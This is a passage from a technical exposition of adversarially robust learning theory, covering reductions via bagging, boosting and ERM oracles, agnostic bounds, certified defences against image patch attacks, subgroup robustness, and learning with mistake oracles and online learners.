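Neither f_1 nor f_2 distinguishes the two points, but the target gives them opposite labels. The construction repeats all the points in many separate blocks and independently shuffles their positions within each block. A test example almost certainly comes from a block that the training set does not cover. In that block, the learner can find the two points by evaluating f_1 and f_2, but it cannot tell which is positive. A predictor that gives both points the same label is wrong on one of them, and a predictor that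 gives them different labels has an even chance of being wrong on both. Either way, the predictor makes a robust mistake about half the time.

A third hypothesis, f_3, would reveal which point is which, even if f_3 is not the target. A majority vote of any three different hypotheses is right at every perturbation, because at most one of the three is wrong at each.

For larger d, each point can have up to 2^d − 1 exceptions. If a learner has at most d* − 1 = 2(2^d − 1) hypotheses, we can split them into two halves of at most 2^d − 1 each. One half provides the exceptions for a positive point and the other half for a negative point, and all the returned hypotheses behave the same way on both points. With d* different hypotheses, no such split exists, and their majority vote is correct at every perturbation.

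An RERM that breaks ties in an unusual way could also leak information about how the points are arranged through its choice of hypothesis. But the sequence of returned hypotheses carries at most (d* − 1)·log(K + 1) units of information, and Montasser uses so many blocks that this hardly helps in an average block. The expected robust risk remains above 0.49.

### How much data the lower bound allows

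The bound holds for every sample size m, but the construction changes with m. For d = 1 and m = 10, the construction uses about 10^38 hypotheses and 88 million blocks. Each training example rules out all but about one in 3,000 of the wrong hypotheses, so about 3,000 wrong hypotheses remain after ten examples, and two calls are unlikely to find the target. After 12 examples, the target would almost certainly be the only hypothesis left, and a single RERM call would return it.

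The theorem therefore shows that no sample size depending only on d, ε and δ is enough for all classes if the learner makes fewer than d* calls. It does not identify one class that remains hard however much data there is. PAC learning bounds, including the one for bagging, usually give sample sizes of this form, so the two theorems are compatible.

The construction also needs very many perturbations. A single RERM call succeeds with about d log |U| / ε examples, so it can fail with m examples only if log |U| is large compared with m/d. In the example with d = 1 and m = 10, |U| is about 10^38. If |U| is a few thousand, a developer can avoid the d* calls by collecting somewhat more data.

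The learner must also lack a description of the class, as with the log |U| bound on learner calls. A learner given the arrangement of the points in every block could label them correctly without calling RERM.

### Bagging with an exact ERM

Montasser does not derive what the new theorem implies for a wrapper that has only an ordinary learner, so the bounds below for exact ERM and for a general base learner are derived here from the published theorems.

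The case of an exact ERM is simpler, because in the realizable setting, running it on an inflated bootstrap sample is equivalent to an RERM call on the original sample. Bagging therefore learns robustly with on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples and d* + log(1/δ) ERM calls, neither of which depends on |U|.

This does not contradict the lower bound of log |U| on learner calls, because that bound does not hold for an exact ERM that accepts datasets of any size. Avoiding the logarithm requires larger calls. With 10,000 training examples and 1,000 perturbations each, a bootstrap sample contains about 4,000 different examples on average, so each ERM call has to fit about four million points. If |U| is infinite, the inflated dataset is too, and an ordinary ERM cannot process it.

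The extra calls remove the factor of log |U| from the sample size needed with a single ERM call on the full inflated dataset. For linear predictors, where d* is proportional to d, the extra calls can be worthwhile when log |U| is in the thousands, as it is for small images. When d* is exponential in d, a developer might prefer to collect more data.

The lower bound of d* on RERM calls also holds for exact ERM calls. In Montasser's construction, the points in the blocks have no perturbations other than themselves, so calling RERM on them is the same as calling ERM. Every hypothesis labels the original inputs +1, so including them in a dataset does not change which hypotheses minimise the empirical risk. A reduction with fewer than d* ERM calls would therefore be a learner with fewer than d* RERM calls. Up to constant factors, the worst classes need d* exact ERM calls.

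### Replacing the outer boosting loop

ZeroRobustLoss, the inner procedure of the general reduction, can replace RERM, though an ordinary PAC learner that may err on a third of its data cannot do so directly. Bagging can then replace the reduction's outer loop by running ZeroRobustLoss once on each bootstrap sample and taking a majority vote of the resulting predictors.

The bagging theorem's conditions hold, but for the larger class of votes that ZeroRobustLoss returns. For this class, the bounds of Montasser and colleagues on the VC dimension and its dual, of order d·d*·log d* and d*·log d*, replace d and d* in the theorem. ZeroRobustLoss also uses random numbers to draw samples for the base learner and to select voters. These numbers are independent of the training set, so the extension to randomised RERMs applies.

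The resulting reduction needs on the order of

(d·d*·log d* + log(1/δ)) / ε training examples and

(d*·log d* + log(1/δ)) × (log m + log |U|) calls to the base learner.

The second line gives the expected number of calls, since ZeroRobustLoss repeats a call when the base learner's error is too high. The table compares this with the other options, leaving out constants, logarithms of d, d* and 1/ε, and the terms for δ.

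| Method | Oracle | Calls | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boosting loops | PAC learner | log² (m\|U\|) | d·d*²/ε |
| One boosting loop | PAC learner | log (m\|U\|) | d·d*·log \|U\| / ε |
| Bagging with ZeroRobustLoss | PAC learner | d*·log (m\|U\|) | d·d*/ε |
| Bagging with inflated samples | Exact ERM | d* | d/ε |

For a fixed class, the number of calls is now linear in log |U|, which matches the lower bound's dependence on |U|. The sample size does not depend on |U|. The factor of d* remains, but the class in that lower bound has d* = 2, so the bound does not show whether the factor is necessary for an ordinary learner.

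Whether bagging reduces the total number of calls depends on how d* compares with log |U|. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 perturbations, two boosting loops take about 2.3 million rounds. One run of ZeroRobustLoss on a bootstrap sample takes up to 1,806 rounds, so bagging needs fewer rounds only if there are fewer than about 1,290 voters. A class with a large d* would need more voters, and boosting would make fewer calls. For the small colour image with 17^3,072 perturbations, each run takes almost a million rounds, so bagging with 1,000 voters would need about a billion rounds, compared with about 950 billion for the two boosting loops.

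The gain in elapsed time is more dependable, because all the runs of ZeroRobustLoss can proceed in parallel. In the example with 1,000 perturbations, each run makes about 2,700 calls in sequence, counting repeated calls. With one machine per run and one second per call, training would take about 45 minutes, compared with 40 days for the two boosting loops. With one hour per call, it would take less than four months, compared with about 400 years.

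## When no hypothesis is perfectly robust: the reduction that uses empirical risk minimisation

Bagging and the general reduction both assume that some hypothesis in H has zero robust risk. In the agnostic setting, where the learner only has to come close to OPT, calling ERM on the inflated dataset can fail badly, even when there are few perturbations.

OPT can be above zero because H is too limited, or because examples with opposite labels share perturbations. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, worked out how much robust risk such overlaps make unavoidable. We can join each positive input to every negative input with which it shares a perturbation. Any predictor is robustly wrong on at least one input of each joined pair, so the inputs it gets wrong form a vertex cover, meaning a set that contains at least one input from each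 pair. Conversely, for any vertex cover, some predictor is robustly correct on all the inputs outside it, because no two of those inputs with opposite labels share a perturbation. The lowest possible robust risk is therefore the smallest probability of a vertex cover. On the line with shifts of −3, 0 or +3, the two examples form one joined pair, which gives the OPT of 1/2 found earlier.

### Counting points instead of examples

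ERM on the inflated dataset minimises the number of misclassified perturbations, whereas RERM minimises the number of examples with at least one misclassified perturbation. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*, by Ahmadi, Blum, Montasser and Stangl, gives a case in which this difference is about as large as it can be. H is the class of thresholds on the line, and there are n negative examples at −1 and n positive examples at 1, each with n perturbations. For n = 1,000, the perturbations are as follows.

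| Examples | Where their 1,000 perturbations lie |
|---|---|
| 999 negative | all at −0.75 |
| 1 negative | all at 0 |
| 999 positive | one at 0, the other 999 at 0.75 |
| 1 positive | all at 0.75 |

Only the label of the point 0 is in question. A threshold that labels it −1 gets 999 points wrong, one for each of 999 positive examples. A threshold that labels it +1 gets 1,000 points wrong, but they all belong to the same negative example. ERM picks the first threshold because 999 is less than 1,000. That threshold makes a robust mistake on 999 of the 2,000 examples, while the second makes a robust mistake on only one. For general n, the first threshold makes robust mistakes on a fraction (n − 1)/2n of the examples, and the second on 1/2n.

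Suppose the best hypothesis is robustly wrong on a share OPT_S of the training examples. It misclassifies at most |U| points for each of those examples, and ERM misclassifies no more points in total than the best hypothesis does. Each robust mistake by ERM involves at least one misclassified point, so its share of robust mistakes is at most |U|·OPT_S. In the realizable setting, OPT_S is zero, so the problem disappears.

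### Reweighting the perturbations of each example

In the table, the 999 positive examples lose out because each has only one perturbation at 0, with a thousandth of the example's weight. If each of these examples put all its weight on that one perturbation, ERM would choose the better threshold. The algorithm of Feige and colleagues finds such weights by itself. It takes a step size η and a number of rounds T, and works as follows:

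1. Give every perturbation of every training example the weight 1.
2. Within each example, divide the weights by their sum. The results are the shares P_i(z), which add up to 1 for each example i.
3. Call ERM on the weighted points. It returns the hypothesis h_t that minimises the average, over the examples, of the total share on misclassified perturbations.
4. Multiply the weight of every perturbation that h_t misclassifies by 1 + η. Leave the other weights as they are.
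5. Go back to step 2. After T rounds, output the majority vote of h_1, …, h_T.

With η = 0.025 in the example, the negative example puts a total share of 1 on the point 0 in the first round, and the positive examples put 0.999 there, so ERM labels it −1. Step 4 then raises the weight of the 999 positive perturbations at 0, and their combined share grows to 1.024. ERM therefore labels the point +1 in the second round, which misclassifies all 1,000 perturbations of the one negative example. Their weights all grow by the same factor, so their shares stay the same and ERM labels 0 as +1 in every later round. The final vote makes one robust mistake in 2,000 examples.

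The separate normalisation in step 2 is essential. α-Boost, which the general reduction uses, normalises over all points together, so the weight of the hopeless negative example would keep growing until ERM switched back to satisfy it. In the algorithm of Feige and colleagues, weight moves only among the perturbations of a single example, not between examples.

### The algorithm as a zero-sum game

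Feige and colleagues describe learning as a zero-sum game between a learner and an adversary. The learner chooses a probability distribution over hypotheses, and the adversary chooses one over the perturbations of each training example. The learner's loss is the average probability of a wrong prediction. In the algorithm, the shares P_i(z) are the adversary's probabilities, and ERM finds the learner's best response to them. The adversary then shifts weight towards the perturbations that have caused wrong predictions.

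The learner can always play the single hypothesis with the fewest robust mistakes, so the value of the game is at most OPT_S, and it can be much lower. Suppose one example has three perturbations, and three hypotheses are each wrong on only one perturbation, different for each hypothesis. No hypothesis is robust, so OPT_S is 1, but a uniform mixture of the three is wrong with probability only 1/3 at each perturbation.

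A short calculation shows that the algorithm's hypotheses do nearly as well as OPT_S on average. Let F_i(t) be the share of example i on perturbations that h_t misclassifies. In round t, the sum of the example's weights grows by a factor of exactly 1 + ηF_i(t). It starts at no more than |U|, so it ends at no more than |U| times e raised to the power of η times the sum of all the F_i(t). Now consider the perturbation of example i that the hypotheses misclassified most often, and let M_i be the number of rounds in which this happened. Its weight alone is (1 + η)^(M_i), which cannot exceed the sum. Taking logarithms and using ln(1 + η) ≥ η − η²/2 gives

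M_i / T ≤ (average of F_i(t) over the rounds) + ln |U| / (ηT) + η/2.

With η = ε/4 and T = 32 ln |U| / ε², each of the last two terms is ε/8. The average of F_i(t) over all examples is what ERM minimises in round t. The hypothesis with the fewest robust mistakes would score at most OPT_S, since it loses nothing on the examples where it is robust and at most 1 on each of the others. ERM scores no more than that. Therefore

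average of M_i / T over the training examples ≤ OPT_S + ε/4.

(The published proof uses a cruder bound on the logarithm, which gives about 0.35ε in place of ε/4.)

This argument also works with approximate ERM. If each call returns a hypothesis whose weighted error is within β of the minimum, the right-hand side increases by β. The algorithm could therefore call ERM on a random sample drawn according to the shares instead of on all m|U| points, but it would still have to track all the weights.

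### From a mixture to a majority vote

M_i / T is the probability that a hypothesis drawn at random from h_1, …, h_T is wrong at the worst perturbation of example i. A predictor that draws a new hypothesis for every prediction therefore has an average loss of at most OPT_S + ε/4 on the training set. Feige and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for new examples when H is finite. This guarantee assumes that the adversary picks a perturbation before the random draw. An attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly gets around this. If the predictor is wrong with probability 5% at some perturbation, 20 attempts produce one mistake on average.

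A fixed majority vote avoids this weakness, but its guarantee is weaker by a factor of 2. The vote can be wrong at a perturbation of example i only if at least half the hypotheses are wrong there, so M_i / T ≥ 1/2. The average of M_i / T is at most OPT_S + ε/4, so by Markov's inequality, M_i / T ≥ 1/2 for at most a 2·OPT_S + ε/2 fraction of the examples.

Ahmadi and colleagues combined this step with a bound for new examples. Their theorem covers every H of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map with finite |U|. With T = 32 ln |U| / ε² calls to ERM and enough training data, the vote has, with probability at least 1 − δ,

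R_U ≤ 2·OPT + ε.

The vote's robust risk can be close to twice OPT, so the factor of 2 is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose there are three equally likely examples and three hypotheses, each robustly right on a different example and wrong on every perturbation of the other two. Each hypothesis then has a robust risk of 2/3, so OPT is 2/3. The shares never change, because each hypothesis is either right on all perturbations of an example or wrong on all of them. If ERM breaks ties at random, each example is misclassified in about two thirds of the rounds, so the vote is wrong on all three. Its robust risk is 1, which is 1.5 times OPT. The ratio gets arbitrarily close to 2 in versions with more examples, where each hypothesis is wrong on just over half of them. Adding examples that every hypothesis gets robustly right lowers OPT without changing the ratio.

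The theorem's bound of 2·OPT + ε is useful only if OPT is below 1/4. A predictor that always outputs the more common label is unaffected by perturbations, so its robust risk is already at most 1/2.

### The number of calls and training examples

For |U| = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm makes about 22,100 calls to ERM. As in boosting, the calls must run one after another, so they take about six hours in total at one second each, or about two and a half years at one hour each. Raising |U| to a million only doubles the number of calls, to 44,200, but lowering ε to 0.01 multiplies it by 100.

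The early estimates for this algorithm grew faster than |U| because the number of rounds contained a factor of m. That factor disappears when the loss is averaged over the examples.

The sample size has improved less. Up to a logarithmic factor and a term for δ, the theorem requires

d·(ln |U|)² / ε⁴ training examples.

One factor of ln |U| comes from the number of voters. Votes of T hypotheses form a class whose VC dimension is of order d·T·log T, and T is proportional to ln |U| / ε². The other factor comes from the bound on the robust loss class, which multiplies the dimension by log |U|. Uniform convergence in the agnostic setting then divides by another ε². With d = 10, |U| = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the expression is about 31 million, including its logarithmic factor but not the unknown constant. A single RERM call needs about 6,900 examples by a similar count, and its guarantee has no factor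 of 2.

The algorithm's advantage is that it needs only ERM, but exact ERM is a stronger assumption here than in the realizable setting. For linear predictors, for example, finding a perfect fit is easy when one exists, but minimising the number of errors is NP-hard in general.

### Reaching OPT with robust ERM

Another route avoids the factor of 2 by first discarding the examples that cannot be fitted. Montasser and colleagues adapted it in 2019 from a method of David, Moran and Yehudayoff for ordinary learning. In August 2026, Montasser combined it with bagging. The procedure has three steps:

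1. Call RERM once on the whole training set S, and discard every example on which the returned hypothesis makes a robust mistake. The remaining set S′ is the largest part of S that any hypothesis in H fits robustly.
2. Run α-Boost on S′, counting an example as wrong if any of its perturbations is wrong. In each round, draw on the order of d examples from S′ according to the weights, and run bagging on them to get a predictor with a robust error of at most 1/3.
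3. Output the majority vote of these predictors, each of which is itself a vote.

The use of robust loss in step 2, which *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) also describes, means that the boosted vote is robustly right on all of S′. Its share of robust mistakes on S is therefore at most OPT_S. Boosting takes on the order of log m rounds, so about d log m training examples determine the final vote. The compression argument from the general reduction has an agnostic version, in which the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. It gives

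R_U ≤ OPT + O( √( (d log² m + log(1/δ)) / m ) )

with O(d*·(log m + log(1/δ))) calls to RERM. The bound does not depend on |U|, so it also holds for infinite perturbation sets. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, it asks for about 140,000 examples if we ignore the constant, compared with 31 million for the ERM algorithm.

| Method | Oracle | Calls | Training examples | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call on the training set | RERM | 1 | d·log \|U\| / ε² | OPT + ε |
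| Reweighting and voting | ERM | 32 ln \|U\| / ε² | d·ln² \|U\| / ε⁴ | 2·OPT + ε |
| Boosted bagging | RERM | d*·log m | d/ε² | OPT + ε |

The table leaves out the terms for δ, the unspecified constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

If a reduction has only an ordinary PAC learner, the route through S′ takes time exponential in d. In 2020, Montasser and colleagues also considered agnostic boosting, a method that Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade published in 2009 for data that no hypothesis fits. The accuracy required of the base learner scales with |U|², so the sample size again depends on |U|.

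### Why the ERM algorithm's vote cannot replace the exact RERM

Only the first call in boosted bagging needs a true RERM. All later calls use examples from S′, which some hypothesis fits robustly, so for finite |U| an exact ERM on inflated samples can replace the RERM in those calls. One could try to replace the first call as well, by running the algorithm of Feige and colleagues and keeping the examples on which its vote is robust.

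This does not work because the vote need not belong to H. If three hypotheses are each wrong on a different perturbation of an example, their vote is robust on it, so the procedure would keep the example even when no hypothesis in H is robust on it. The next ERM call would then return a hypothesis that makes a mistake, which the proof for bagging does not allow. Even without this problem, the vote may be wrong on twice as many examples as necessary, so the factor of 2 would come back.

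The first problem is solved by a stricter rule, which keeps an example only if each of its perturbations was misclassified in at most a fraction 1/2 − γ of the rounds, for some small γ. Then h_1, …, h_T have an average error of at most 1/2 − γ under any weighting of the kept examples' perturbations. ERM must do at least as well, and any fixed advantage over 1/2 is enough for boosting. The two loops of the general reduction therefore produce a vote that is robustly correct on all the kept examples, although the smaller advantage means they need more rounds and more voters. By Markov's inequality, the discarded fraction is at most (OPT_S + ε/4) / (1/2 − γ), which is close to 2·OPT_S + ε/2.

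The compression argument then applies. With γ proportional to ε, the sample size is about d·d*²/ε⁴ up to logarithmic factors, regardless of |U|. This derivation combines published steps but goes beyond Montasser's 2023 thesis, which left open whether an ERM-based method could avoid the dependence on |U|. The factor of 2 remains, and the number of ERM calls still grows with log |U|.

### Defending images against patches

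Ahmadi and colleagues had in mind a practical defence against patch attacks, in which the adversary replaces a small region of an image with any content, for instance by sticking a printed patch on an object. A square of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of an image of 224 by 224. It has 2^24,576 possible designs, and the adversary can put it anywhere in the image.

*PatchCleanser* (2021), by Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal, introduced a defence that works with any image classifier and replaces all these attacks with a short list of maskings. Each mask blanks out one block of the image, and the masks are chosen so that every possible patch lies entirely under at least one of them. If neighbouring masks are s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, masks p + s − 1 pixels wide are enough, as *PatchCURE* (2023) explains. For the 32-pixel patch, masks 64 pixels wide and 33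 pixels apart need six positions in each direction, or 36 in all.

To classify an image, the defence applies each mask in turn and compares the 36 predictions. If they all agree, it outputs that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask in turn. If the second mask never changes the prediction, the defence outputs that label. If no mask passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

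The guarantee applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks when there is no patch. Suppose an adversary adds a patch to such an image. Some mask covers the patch completely, and applying it gives the same image as if there were no patch, so the classifier labels the masked image correctly. If all 36 predictions agree, they are therefore all correct. If they disagree, a mask with a wrong prediction fails the test, because one of its second masks covers the patch and produces the correct label. The mask that covers the patch passes, so the defence outputs the correct label whether or not that label was in the majority.

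Robustness to unlimited patches thus follows from robustness to a finite perturbation set. With 36 masks, each image has only 666 maskings, including those where the two masks coincide. The robust risk against patches is at most the underlying classifier's robust risk on these maskings. If that classifier is a vote produced by the ERM algorithm, the robust risk against patches is at most 2·OPT + ε, where OPT is defined with respect to the maskings.

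The standard measure of such a defence is certified robust accuracy, which *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) defines as the share of test images that are provably classified correctly under every allowed attack. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% accuracy without an attack and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with a single label, and extended the method to images with several labels.

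The agnostic setting is the realistic one here, since 37.9% of the images have no certificate. PatchCleanser adds randomly masked images to the training set and then trains its classifier as usual, which is a heuristic for ERM on the inflated dataset. In principle, it can fail in the same way as in the example with thresholds. But if 37.9% were the lowest robust risk that any network could reach on the maskings, the theorem's bound of 2·OPT would guarantee a certified accuracy of only about 24%, far below what PatchCleanser already achieves.

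The ERM algorithm would also need a lot of computation. For 666 maskings and ε = 0.1, it would train about 20,800 networks. Classifying one image would take about 750,000 network evaluations even if all the masks agreed. Ahmadi and colleagues ran no experiments on images, and they caution that their result is not a recommendation to boost neural networks, whose capacity is so large that boosting may not help. They present it as a proof of concept that plain ERM can be enough when something like masking has first reduced the number of perturbations.

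### Protecting every subgroup

A low average robust risk can hide a high risk for some part of the population. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that analyses video frame by frame. A robust error of 1% may be harmless if the mistakes are scattered, but dangerous if they fall on consecutive frames. An adversary might also target a particular demographic group.

Suppose the examples fall into g separate groups, and OPT_max is the lowest robust risk that a single hypothesis in H can achieve on its worst group. To compete with OPT_max, Ahmadi and colleagues add a second layer of boosting around the algorithm of Feige and colleagues. The outer layer gives each group a weight, starting at 1/g, and splits it equally among the group's examples. The inner algorithm runs with these weights and returns a vote. The outer layer then multiplies each group's weight by 1 − (ε/3)·a,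 where a is the share of the group on which the vote is robust, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Groups on which the vote did badly count for more in the next round. After 9 ln g / ε² rounds, the method outputs the majority vote of all the inner votes.

The published theorem bounds the final vote's robust error on every group of the training set by 2·(OPT_max + ε), but its proof wrongly assumes that an inner vote is robustly wrong no more often than its members are on average. The earlier case of three hypotheses that are each right on one of three examples is a counterexample, because each hypothesis is wrong on two of the three examples but their vote is wrong on all three. Accounting for the inner vote adds another factor of 2, so the argument only supports a bound of 4·(OPT_max + ε).

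A small change to the method restores the published bound. The outer layer can score each group by the average loss of its inner hypotheses at the worst perturbation. The game argument bounds this average directly. At the end, the hypotheses from all rounds vote together instead of in two stages, so the proof uses Markov's inequality only once.

The second layer multiplies the number of calls. With ten groups, 1,000 perturbations and ε = 0.1, the reduction runs about 2,070 outer rounds with about 24,900 ERM calls each, or roughly 52 million calls in total.

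Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona's earlier method (2021), which learns for many groups at once but without an adversary, competes on each group with the best hypothesis for that group. OPT_max is a weaker standard. If every hypothesis has a robust risk of at least 20% on one hard group, the theorem cannot guarantee a risk below 40% on any other group, even if 1% would be easy to reach there. Other methods can handle robust loss but need to know which group an input belongs to at test time. The predictor of Ahmadi and colleagues does not use this information, which matters if the groups reflect protected characteristics or if the group is what the classifier is meant to predict.

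Groups may also overlap, in which case an example in several groups receives a share of each group's weight. Small groups are harder to protect on new data, because the guarantee for a group includes an extra error of ε divided by the group's probability. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, ε must be well below 0.01 for the bound to be informative, and at ε = 0.001 the calculation for ten groups gives about 5 × 10^15 ERM calls.

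## Learning when the perturbations cannot be listed

A reduction that makes few learner calls can still require a lot of computation. The general reduction and the ERM algorithm for the agnostic setting both have to track up to m|U| weights, so neither can handle an infinite perturbation set. A program can often answer queries about such a set without listing it, and what a reduction can achieve depends on which queries the program can answer.

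### Drawing perturbations by weight

The general reduction uses the list mainly to draw points according to their boosting weights, so in 2020 Montasser and colleagues proposed replacing it with a sampling oracle. The oracle takes an input x and a function E that assigns a number to every possible input. It draws a perturbation z from U(x) with probability proportional to e^(E(z)), and also computes the sum of e^(E(z)) over U(x), up to a constant factor.

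By α-Boost's update rule, the weight of a perturbation z with the label y before normalisation is e^(E(z)), where

E(z) = −2α × (number of hypotheses so far that label z as y).

The reduction only has to store the hypotheses. To draw a point, it picks a training example with probability proportional to the total weight of its perturbations, then calls the oracle to draw one of them. Suppose the first hypothesis on the line is the threshold at 2.5. The point 2 keeps a weight of 1, and the other five points drop to 0.88 each. The positive example has a total weight of 2.76 and the negative example 2.65, so the reduction picks the positive example with probability 51%. The oracle then returns 2 with probability 36%. The reduction therefore draws 2 with probability about 18.5%, the same as with explicit reweighting.

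The sampling oracle avoids storage proportional to |U|, but the number of boosting rounds still grows with log |U|. The oracle can also be hard to build. The simplest method is to draw perturbations uniformly and keep each with probability equal to its weight. But boosting moves weight onto the few perturbations that the hypotheses get wrong. If one perturbation in a million holds nearly all the weight, the method needs about a million draws to find it.

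A sampling oracle that accepts every function E can also attack any predictor. Let E(z) be ln |U| + 3 where the predictor is wrong and 0 where it is right. If at least one perturbation fools the predictor, the oracle returns one that does with probability above 95%. Building such an oracle is therefore at least as hard as building an almost perfect attack.

### Asking for a mistake

A mistake oracle, which answers the simpler kind of query introduced at the start, either certifies that a predictor is right on all of U(x) or returns a perturbation that the predictor gets wrong. Adversarial training uses an attack in place of this oracle. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, changes an image in small steps that increase the network's loss while keeping the image inside U(x). Unlike a mistake oracle, it cannot certify that the network is robust.

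When the perturbations are given as a finite list, an exact ERM can fit all of them in one call. Montasser and colleagues state that a reduction that uses a mistake oracle instead may need |U| queries, even if its base learner is an ERM whose hypotheses have VC dimension 1.

Thresholds give a short proof of nearly the same bound for deterministic reductions. A negative example and a positive example lie on a line, with the negative one on the left and 1,024 points between them. D gives each example probability 1/2, and both are in the training set. Some of the 1,024 points are perturbations of one example or the other. Every perturbation of the negative example lies to the left of every perturbation of the positive one, so some threshold is robust. The reduction B is given all this except which points are perturbations. Since B already has the class, calls to an ERM give it no new information.

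The oracle can answer so that each query leaves at least half of the undecided points undecided. Suppose B asks about a predictor f on the negative example:

- If f labels any point in the left half of the undecided points +1, the oracle returns the leftmost such point as a perturbation. All points to its right stay undecided.
- If f labels the whole left half −1, the oracle certifies f. The left half stays undecided, and any further perturbations will come from there.

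If f is wrong on a perturbation that the oracle has already returned, the oracle returns it again. Queries about the positive example work the same way, with left and right exchanged.

After ten queries, at least one point is still undecided. Whatever label B's final predictor gives this point, the point could be a perturbation of the example with the opposite label, which would make the robust risk at least 1/2. Each example has at most 12 perturbations in this construction: itself, up to ten that the oracle returned, and the last undecided point. Ten queries are therefore not enough for 12 perturbations. The same argument with 2^998 points shows that 998 queries are not enough for 1,000 perturbations, and a continuous range contains enough points for this.

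### Using an online learner

The oracle can keep B running because a learner of thresholds can make a new mistake on each new point. A base learner that makes only a limited number of mistakes avoids this problem. An online learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts each label, and then sees the correct one. It has mistake bound M if it makes at most M mistakes on every sequence that some hypothesis in H labels correctly. Unlike a PAC guarantee, this bound holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs and their order. We can assume that the learner changes its hypothesis only after a mistake.

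Montasser and colleagues use such a learner in a simple reduction:

1. Take the next training example (x, y) and ask the mistake oracle about the current hypothesis.
2. If the oracle returns a perturbation z, give (z, y) to the online learner and use its new hypothesis from then on.
3. Stop when a hypothesis has passed (1/ε) ln((M + 1)/δ) examples in a row, and output it.

In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in H correctly labels every perturbation that the oracle returns. The learner therefore makes at most M mistakes and produces at most M + 1 hypotheses. A hypothesis with robust risk above ε passes one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it passes the required number in a row with probability at most δ/(M + 1). By a union bound, the probability that any such hypothesis passes is at most δ.

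Montasser and colleagues bound the number of training examples, queries and learner calls by 2(M/ε) log(M/δ). The bound does not contain |U|, so it also holds for infinite perturbation sets. The learner updates at most M times.

One of their examples is the class of OR functions, which output +1 when at least one of a chosen set of yes-or-no features is present. For instance, a spam filter might have a vocabulary of 1,000 words, ten of them suspicious, and label an email as spam if it contains any suspicious word. The adversary may add or remove any of the 990 harmless words, so each email has 2^990 variants.

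The online learner starts by treating all 1,000 words as suspicious. When it wrongly labels a legitimate email as spam, it removes every word in that email from its list. Legitimate emails contain no truly suspicious words, so those words stay on the list and the learner never misses spam. Each mistake removes at least one word, so the learner makes at most M = 1,000 mistakes. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 198,000 examples and queries.

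The actual number of mistakes depends on the oracle. If the oracle returns a legitimate email with all 990 harmless words added, the learner removes them all after one mistake. If it returns emails with a single harmless word each, the learner makes 990 mistakes. In both cases, the final hypothesis must pass 100 examples in a row.

### The Littlestone dimension

In this example, the OR functions have VC dimension 1,000, equal to the mistake bound, so requiring an online learner has little downside. For other classes, the best possible mistake bound is much larger than d. Nick Littlestone showed in the 1980s that this best bound equals a quantity now called the Littlestone dimension, written lit.

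The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree that meets two conditions. Each branching point has an input, with the labels −1 and +1 on the two branches below it. For every path from the top to the bottom, some hypothesis in H agrees with all the labels on that path. For thresholds on the points 1 to 7, the top of the tree is 4. The next input is 6 if the label is −1 and 2 if it is +1. A third input then settles the threshold, so lit = 3, while d is only 1.

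An adversary can follow such a tree and declare every prediction wrong, so no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than lit mistakes. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most lit mistakes. It keeps all hypotheses that agree with the labels so far, splits them by the label they give the new input, and predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have the same dimension as the full set, because placing the new input as the root above their trees would give a deeper tree than the full set allows. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least 1.

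For thresholds on all real numbers, the Littlestone dimension (lit) is infinite because the adversary can always pick a point between the remaining candidates. On a computer with 64-bit numbers, lit is 64. In general, a class of N hypotheses has lit ≤ log₂ N, since each path through the tree needs a different hypothesis. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights therefore has lit of at most 16 million.

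### Upper bounds with a perfect attack oracle

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies the mistake oracle further, calling it a "perfect attack oracle". To protect against several kinds of perturbation at once, such as rotations and small pixel changes, a developer can build one oracle for each and query them in turn.

The first algorithm, CycleRobust, goes through the training set repeatedly and updates the online learner after each mistake. It stops after a full pass without mistakes, so its output is robust on the training set. It needs on the order of (lit + log(1/δ))/ε training examples and about m·lit queries.

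This removes a logarithmic factor from the sample size. The proof can use sample compression because at most lit training examples cause updates, and leaving out any of the others does not change the output. If k examples cause updates and the training set is divided into 2k equal blocks, those examples lie in at most k blocks, so the remaining blocks can be used to test the result. There are at most 4^k ways to choose the blocks, compared with the m^k ways to choose the examples in the usual compression argument. With lit = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, CycleRobust needs 358 examples and up to about 3,900 queries, while the single-pass reduction needs up to 594 examples but only one query for each.

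The second algorithm has a sample size that does not depend on lit. It replaces RERM with CycleRobust in the 2019 improper learner, which also needs one perturbation for each pattern of its candidate hypotheses' predictions. To find these, the algorithm gives the oracle a predictor that outputs the correct label only where the candidates' predictions match a pattern already found. The predictor is wrong on any perturbation with a new pattern, so the oracle returns one, and the algorithm repeats this until no new patterns remain. Even without the constants and logarithms in the exponent, the number of queries has a factor of 2^(d²·d*²), which is about 2 × 10^24 for d = d* = 3.

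In 2026, Montasser stated that bagging reduces the number of queries to a polynomial in d and d*, multiplied by lit. He gave no separate proof, but a short one follows from published results. Bagging only needs an RERM, and CycleRobust provides one. In 2021, Steve Hanneke, Roi Livni and Shay Moran gave an online learner that makes O(lit) mistakes and returns votes of O(d*) hypotheses in H. As in bagging with ZeroRobustLoss, the class of these votes replaces H in the bagging theorem, so the method needs about d·d*/ε training examples and about d* runs of CycleRobust, each making O(m·lit) queries.

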